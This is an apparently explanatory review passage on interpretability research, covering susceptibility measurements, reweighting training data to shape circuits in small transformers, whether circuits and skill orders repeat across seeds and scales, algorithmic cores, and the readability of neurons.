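Susceptibility and ablation gave nearly unrelated values for individual tokens in the heads and datasets compared. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibility provides new information. The values are unlikely to be just noise, because susceptibility recovered a known circuit in four seeds. It's unclear whether the method can find a circuit that nobody has already described, because the researchers chose the categories they used to interpret the components, such as repeated phrases and brackets.

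### Hundreds of patterns in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, dropped the fixed categories. They measured the responses of 32 components of Pythia-14M to 780,000 tokens, linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar responses, and searched for clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters.

Many clusters group tokens by function rather than appearance. An asterisk falls in one cluster when it means multiplication and in another when it marks italics. Opening and closing quotation marks also fall in different clusters. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster, and so do the letters h, u, y, o and w when they follow a multiplication sign.

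A language model labeled the clusters, and Gordon and colleagues checked the labels by hand. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. They also compared the clusters with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features chosen from a large set. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature, one that was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Nearly all of these features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

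This shows that two quite different methods find some of the same patterns, but a match is fairly easy to get. Many clusters consist of a single token in similar contexts, and a feature that responds to that token could match even if it doesn't depend on the context. The features also came from Pythia-70M rather than the smaller model, for which none were available.

Another check tested whether the shape of the loss matters. The team replaced the likely weight settings with random noise around the trained weights. They found only 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated, so the loss does add information. But none of the checks changed any training data, so the clusters show which tokens the finished model treats alike, not which text made it do so.

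### Running the table backward

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the response table to choose training data. If dh lists small changes in the amount of each pattern, and dμ lists the resulting changes in each head's average φ, then

dμ = χ · dh

To get a desired dμ, a researcher solves for dh. With the made-up table for heads A and B, suppose the researcher wants to lower head A's value by 1 without changing head B's. The solution is to raise repeated phrases by 0.375 and word endings by 0.125, which changes head A by −3 × 0.375 + 0.125 = −1 and head B by 0.375 − 3 × 0.125 = 0. Adding only repeated phrases would also change head B's value, and the word endings cancel that change.

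Real tables have many more patterns than heads, so many different data changes have the same effect. Wang and Murfet use the pseudoinverse to select the smallest of these changes. The pseudoinverse divides by the strength of each component, so weak components require large changes to the data, and measurement errors in them grow in the same proportion.

### Making induction heads form earlier, or not at all

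The first experiment targeted the second component of the 3-million-parameter model, which contains the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet scored each token in about 4,000 steps' worth of training text by its position on that component. They then multiplied the loss on the tokens most typical of induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and left the loss on ordinary tokens unchanged. For each setting, they trained four models for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the same text several times.

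With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger than in the unweighted models. The unweighted models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Chen and colleagues only delayed the circuit, probably because they removed less than Wang and Murfet, who almost prevented it. Chen and colleagues ignored about a tenth of the sequences during part of training, and the rest still contained plenty of repetition. Wang and Murfet removed the reward for predicting repeated tokens throughout the text and for the whole run.

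The comparison with unweighted training shows that the change in data caused the change in the circuit, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities were needed to choose the tokens. A simple rule, such as ignoring the loss on repeated phrases, would probably stop induction heads from forming. Wang and Murfet didn't compare their weights with such a rule, or with equally large weights on random tokens. As a side effect, a weight of 0 also changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

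### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The second experiment is a better test because the right data isn't obvious in advance. Transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested, a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each parenthesis but the wrong order. A model could therefore fit every training example either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the number of each parenthesis. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

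When two solutions have the same loss, singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as "(())))". They should raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
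- "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind and spend more of their length with closing parentheses ahead, such as ")))(()". They should raise the LLC of the counting solution.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them doesn't tell the model which rule is right. The team trained 100 models on each dataset, using 10 seeds and 10 data orders:

| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
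|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Toward counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Toward nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and in the first, all 100 models learned to count. But when the team measured LLCs on the new datasets, the explanation held for only one of the shifts. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of nesting models and barely affected counting models, as planned. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of counting models, but they lowered the LLC of every model, most of all in nesting models. The LLC gap still moved in favor of nesting, so the intervention worked, but not in the way the team had predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a linear approximation.

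With only two interventions, both shifts would go the right way by chance one time in four. The first shift is large enough that it probably wasn't due to chance, but it is weaker evidence that the method can reliably choose a direction. Adding the same number of other unbalanced strings would have been a useful control.

### Removing and growing a fin

Wang and Murfet also returned to the spacing fin from the Embryology plots, the group of spacing tokens ordered by how many others precede them. When they retrained the model on text with each run of spaces replaced by a single space, the fin smeared out. They then tried to create a similar structure by replacing half of all closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50. A new fin appeared, ordered by the number of preceding brackets.

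These changes were chosen by inspecting the plots rather than by inverting a table, so they test only whether data can reshape the structure that susceptibilities reveal. The removal of the fin is easier to interpret because the plots before and after use the same ordinary text. The plot with the new fin uses the altered text, which has far more long runs of brackets than the text in the original model's plot, so part of the fin may come from the tokens plotted. Plotting the original model's responses to the altered text would show whether it does.

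### Costs and approximations

An influence score estimates whether a passage pushes a head's weights toward a chosen behavior. Susceptibility, as these teams use it, estimates a pattern's effect on how freely a head's weights can vary. The LLC measures a similar freedom for a whole model. Influence and susceptibility are closely related, because replacing φ with the loss on a test example turns susceptibility into a Bayesian version of the influence function.

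For a single known head, influence scores take much less compute than susceptibilities. Scoring about 2 billion tokens for one head of Pythia-14M took 12 GPU-hours, while measuring the responses of 32 components to 780,000 tokens took up to five days on 16 faster GPUs. Susceptibility needs a separate random walk for each component, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of a single checkpoint at about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. But it covers many components at once, and the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what each one does.

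Influence functions and susceptibility have different sources of error. Influence functions assume the loss is bowl-shaped and approximate its curvature. Chen and colleagues also count only direct effects on the chosen head, so they miss text that helps an induction head by first improving the previous-token head it depends on. Susceptibility allows for more complicated shapes, but its accuracy depends on how well the random walk explores them, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of the walk's settings is still poorly understood.

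### Interactions and timing

Both methods estimate the effect of a small change and then add up the effects of many. This fails when examples interact. Suppose two passages teach the same thing and either one is enough. Removing one changes almost nothing, so both get low scores, even though removing both would matter. Adding up fixed scores for each sequence also can't predict that the artificial text was better than natural text in small amounts but worse in large ones.

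The methods also give little information about when a model should see the data. Timing may not matter much for induction heads, since useful text from any part of the window worked. But in Singh and colleagues' experiments, bursty prompts produced in-context learning only when training on them started from an early enough checkpoint, and a score from one checkpoint would not show this.

Wang and Murfet calculated their weights for the induction experiment from a finished model and applied them from the first step of a new run, when none of the circuits existed. They hope eventually to measure responses during training and adjust the data as structure forms. For now, the compute required is a serious obstacle. Measuring the responses of the 3-million-parameter model's heads to individual tokens at one checkpoint took about 200 GPU-hours, more than 30 times as many as training the model.

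## Do the findings repeat across random seeds and larger models?

Because such measurements are resource-intensive, researchers often make them on only a few trained models. Before asking whether a result would hold for another seed or a larger model, they have to decide what should repeat. Two models can match in their behavior (such as test accuracy), the order in which they learn skills, the algorithm they use, or the attention heads that carry it out.

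Two models can match on one of these and differ on another. For instance, the Clock and Pizza models both solved modular addition, but their scores depended on the inputs in different ways. Head numbering is also arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to match across seeds. Tracking particular heads makes sense only between checkpoints of one run, or between models that share starting weights.

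### Final behavior across ten seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the ten seeds of each PolyPythias model on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy was similar across seeds at every size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, except for the two unstable runs at the largest size.

The models agreed much less on individual questions. The team measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On two of the tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models start with the same wrong default answers, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

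They also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal vectors. The results developed similarly across seeds, and the curves for different model sizes correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations are a weak test, because any two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly.

In the two unstable runs, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. To look for earlier signs of trouble, the team summarized each checkpoint's weights with simple statistics, such as their overall size, and then fitted a hidden Markov model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs went through the states in order. The unstable runs began to deviate from this order long before their accuracy fell. They entered the third state too early, never moved from it to the fourth, and later returned to states they had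 already left.

The states aren't yet a usable warning, because the team could predict final accuracy from them only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. With the full runs, the states explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy at the largest model size, but this figure overstates how well the method works. The formula uses counts of five states to fit ten runs, and random counts would explain about 44% of the variation on average. Much of the variation also comes from the two failed runs.

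PolyPythias shows that overall performance is usually stable across random seeds in models of up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues didn't look for circuits in the models trained from each seed, so models with similar accuracy could be using the same algorithm or different ones.

### When an average hides two outcomes

Averaging over seeds is reasonable when the runs cluster around one value, but not when they split into two groups. In the sorting experiments, 26% of seeds produced one algorithm and the rest produced another. If the first group sorted every long list correctly and the second sorted none, average accuracy would be 26%, even though each model scored either 100% or 0%.

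Averaging accuracy across seeds can also make a change look gradual. If the share of seeds that succeed rises gradually from 10% in a small model to 90% in a large one, average accuracy rises gradually too, even though each model either succeeds or fails. Median accuracy would instead jump from 0 to 100% when that share passes one half. A researcher who trained only one seed at each size might see a jump at almost any size, or see a larger model fail after a smaller one succeeded.

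Medians can hide failed runs too. Van der Wal and colleagues plotted the median and the middle half of the runs. Two of the ten runs failed, but both fell outside that middle half, and the team identified them by checking each run's score separately.

Averaging over seeds also obscures when and how quickly each model learns, just as averaging over many patterns can smooth a loss curve. Howe's 30 models learned to copy at different times, so their average accuracy would have risen over about 1,750 steps even if each model's accuracy had risen within 50. Plotting every run separately avoids all these problems and requires no more training.

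### The order in which skills appear

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which ten language models learned 91 small tasks. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from Pythia, two generations of OLMo, and LLM360, which includes Amber and Crystal, which was trained on more code.

Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The team counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. The models learned copying first, then changing upper and lower case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need stored knowledge. They learned most of the harder and combined tasks last.

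For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The order was similar even in models trained on quite different text.

Two models can learn tasks in quite different orders even when the correlation between those orders is 0.81. If two models agreed only on which half of the tasks came first, and learned each half in random order, their expected correlation would be 0.75. The team also put all the tasks a model never learned into one group at the end, which can raise the correlation between models that fail on the same hard tasks.

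The agreement also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can get close to its low best score early without being able to do the task. That seems right, but it means the finding applies only to when models become able to do a task.

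A task that combined two others appeared no earlier than either of them in 54 of 76 cases. It appeared before one of them in 19 cases and before both in 3, all of which involved picking out a word's first letter. The model may not use the steps that a researcher would consider components of a task.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of other tasks. They represented each task by a function vector, an average of the model's internal activity just before it answers, and gave more weight to tasks whose vectors were similar to the combined task's. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation over training, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy grew by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the combined tasks have something in common that isn't evident from their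 parts.

The method fills in the held-out task's missing accuracy curve using the accuracy on the other tasks at each checkpoint. It can't forecast that curve before training, because the team built the vectors from correctly answered prompts, so the model must already be able to do the held-out task at least sometimes.

Even if models learn skills in the same order, they may use different algorithms. Nearly any large collection of text contains more examples of copying than of multistep arithmetic, so models could learn copying first whichever circuits they use.

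### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether an algorithm persists. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their most detailed case was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

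Earlier work had found a circuit for this task in GPT-2, and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had a similar one with three steps. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name. The copy-suppression heads helped performance in Pythia but hurt it in GPT-2.

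The heads that did these jobs changed during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held up.

Tigges and colleagues used ablation to test whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step, they disabled the heads that should feed into it and divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling everything that could feed into it. In four models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The ratios stayed fairly steady after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles.

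So a description of the steps can remain accurate after a label such as "name mover" stops applying. But with a ratio of 50%, other parts of the model could still contribute substantially. The four models also trained on the same text in the same order, which makes their agreement less surprising. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one task and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

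### Extracting an algorithmic core

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) compared models without matching their heads. Schiffman looked for an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in a model's internal vectors that carries the computation for a task.

The method records the internal vector at one layer for many inputs and subtracts the average. These differences form the rows of a matrix H. A second matrix, J, holds the gradients, which describe how the outputs would respond to small changes in the vector. Multiplying the two gives

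M = H Jᵀ

Each entry of M estimates how much one input's difference from the average would move an output. A direction matters only if the vectors vary along it and the output responds to it. Suppose the vectors vary by 10 along a first direction, which has no effect on the output, by 1 along a second, where the output changes by 2 per unit, and not at all along a third, where the output would change by 5 per unit. Multiplying the variation by the output's response gives 0, 2 and 0, so only the second direction matters. Looking at variation alone would have selected the first direction, and looking at gradients alone would have selected the third.

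A singular value decomposition of M ranks combinations of directions by their joint effect, and the strongest few form the core. Schiffman then ran two ablations. The first kept only the core, which is sufficient if the model still performs well. The second removed only the core, which is necessary if performance falls to about chance.

The first test used three one-layer transformers of width 64, trained from different seeds on the same four-state Markov chain. Each had a three-dimensional core that was necessary and sufficient. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but after a linear change of coordinates they matched, with correlations averaging about 0.99.

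Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's next position from its current one. Its eigenvalues closely matched those of the Markov chain. The two sets can be compared because eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates. In a two-state chain that switches 10% of the time, for example, the informative eigenvalue is 0.8, because the correlation between the current state and later ones shrinks by a fifth at each step.

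Some of this agreement follows from the task. Four probabilities that add up to one have only three free values, so any accurate model needs about three dimensions. Random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. Still, the experiment shows that comparing the weights directly would miss the match.

Modular addition has more possible solutions. Schiffman trained three two-layer models to add modulo 53, and their cores formed when they grokked, around epoch 800. At the same time, the fitted operation for adding one became a set of rotations. Nanda and colleagues had worked out the waves by hand, but Schiffman's method recovered the rotations without assuming them. The rotation frequencies again differed between seeds.

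With continued weight decay, the cores then grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 by epoch 20,000, and the models came close to using all 26 possible frequencies. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact. The growth makes sense because weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller when the same computation is spread over more waves. One wave of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two waves of strength ½ have a total penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½.

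The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same across checkpoints, but the number Schiffman had to remove to break the model rose sharply. Whether a part is necessary can therefore depend on the checkpoint. The rise may depend on the set-up, since the models of Nanda and colleagues still used only three to five frequencies after 40,000 epochs with weight decay.

### Cores in six language models

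Schiffman then applied the method to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Qwen2.5 (32 billion) and three sizes of GPT-2. The first task was choosing a singular or plural verb to match the subject. The score was the probability that a model favors plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would score 0.5.

In a late layer of each model, keeping only one direction left the score at 0.91 or above, and removing it lowered the score to 0.25 or below. Reflecting the vectors along this direction reversed the model's prediction. After "The key next to the cabinets", one such reflection cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the direction also correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within GPT-2 and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

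This is strong evidence that all six models store grammatical number in a similarly simple way shortly before they use it. It reveals less about the algorithm, because the late direction holds the result rather than the steps the model used to find the subject. A score well below 0.5 after removal is worse than guessing, so something else in the models must favor the wrong verb, perhaps the nearby noun "cabinets".

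Indirect object identification is a better test of an algorithm because it takes several steps. A core at the final word alone was sufficient but not necessary. The models gave the other name when Schiffman reflected the vectors through this core, but they still mostly worked without it. Schiffman therefore extracted two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the final word, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Keeping only these two cores preserved the behavior on new sentences and names, reversing either one reversed the answer, and removing both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69.

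A linear formula predicted how the second core would respond when Schiffman swapped the contents of the first. Each model's own formula explained 77% of the response on average, and a formula transferred from another model explained 60%. With randomly matched coordinates, the transferred formula explained none of the response.

These results extend the 2024 findings to models with other designs and training data, but the models match at a coarser level. The six models pass information about the repeated name to the final word in a similar way, but they may use different heads to do this and may detect the repetition differently.

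### Repeating a mistake

A finding can also repeat because the method produces it whatever the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately did not correct for testing thousands of brain regions at once, standard software found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

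Training more seeds doesn't catch this kind of error, since the method will be wrong in the same way each time. A better check is to run the same analysis on an untrained checkpoint, which model families usually include. For modular addition, Schiffman's method gives such a comparison, because the rotations were absent before grokking. Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

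### Tidy tasks and tidy algorithms

Small-model research may find neat algorithms because of how researchers choose tasks and models. They need a task that a small model can solve and whose possible solutions they can write down. They may then analyze only the models whose structure is clear, as Zhong and colleagues did when they compared the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition. Modular addition also has an exact symmetry that most of language lacks.

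Testing larger models doesn't fully answer this objection, because verb agreement and indirect object identification are also tidy tasks whose prompts follow templates. Schiffman's results show that tidy mechanisms exist in a model with 32 billion parameters, but they don't show how much of the model's behavior those mechanisms explain.

Results from small models trained on ordinary text suggest that the worry is justified. In Wang and colleagues' two-layer model, only a few heads followed a rule as simple as induction, and most heads mainly handled common phrases.

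### Are small models easier or harder to read?

A model's architecture and spare capacity may also affect how easy it is to understand. Many researchers believe that networks use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A value of 1 written along one direction then also reads as −0.5 along each of the other two.

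Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study how this affects someone reading the weights of a one-layer transformer. Two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected because both pass through the same narrow residual stream. These interference weights are useless or even harmful, but they look like part of an algorithm. This is a serious problem for tables like those of Elhage and colleagues, because their billions of entries all pass through a stream of at most a few thousand dimensions.

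Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons of MLP layers, where interference would add too much noise. She limits the claim to models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. If she is right, a model that learns only modular addition differs from a language model in how much of its capacity it uses, as well as in size. A narrow model trained on web text could be closer to full capacity than a large one. Researchers would then need to vary both a model's size and how much it has to learn relative to that size.

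In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that early models were hard to read because of flaws in their architecture and in researchers' tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were all broadly readable.

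The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The difference could come from the model's size, its architecture or better tools, so it doesn't show that larger language models are easier to interpret. A fair comparison would require training one modern architecture at several sizes and scoring all the neurons the same way.

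Cammarata also gives a reason to keep checkpoints. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In the finished model, the neuron seems to respond to two unrelated patterns, but earlier checkpoints show how they are connected. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most neurons that still look like arbitrary mixtures.

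Two other studies from November 2026 support reading neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, finds that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. In its samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, topics that seem unrelated.

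These findings concern neurons in MLP layers, so they don't contradict Turner and colleagues, who study connections through the residual stream. They also fit Linsefors' view that only the residual stream is compressed. For small models, they suggest that a neuron may look unreadable because the model's design is outdated or the neuron is poorly described, and that neurons in larger models won't necessarily be harder to read.

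### What counts as the same circuit?

Researchers can't agree on whether a circuit repeats if they mean different things by "circuit". The forum discussion *What is a circuit?* contrasts two common meanings. A circuit can be a set of model parts that researchers identify by ablation, or a sequence of operations on features, regardless of which parts perform them. When the name-mover head in Pythia stopped performing that role and other heads took over, the circuit changed in the first sense but not in the second.

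The first meaning also depends on a cutoff. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. A 95% cutoff would usually require more connections, so two models could share a circuit at one cutoff but not at the other.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) thinks that deciding where one circuit ends and another begins is a deeper problem than most researchers assume. He or she had pictured circuits as competing for survival during training, and had treated their boundaries as a detail to settle later. CarolusRenniusVitellius now regards the boundaries as the main source of confusion, because the competition picture makes different predictions depending on where they are drawn. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* suggests working backward from the idea that the parts of a circuit survive or disappear together, by looking for the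 things that training selects as a group.

Checkpoints show which parts of a model strengthen and weaken at the same time, so researchers can try grouping the parts on that basis. Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest that these groups may not be stable. In-context learning shared its second layer with the strategy that replaced it, so a researcher would assign that layer to different groups depending on which stretch of training they examined.
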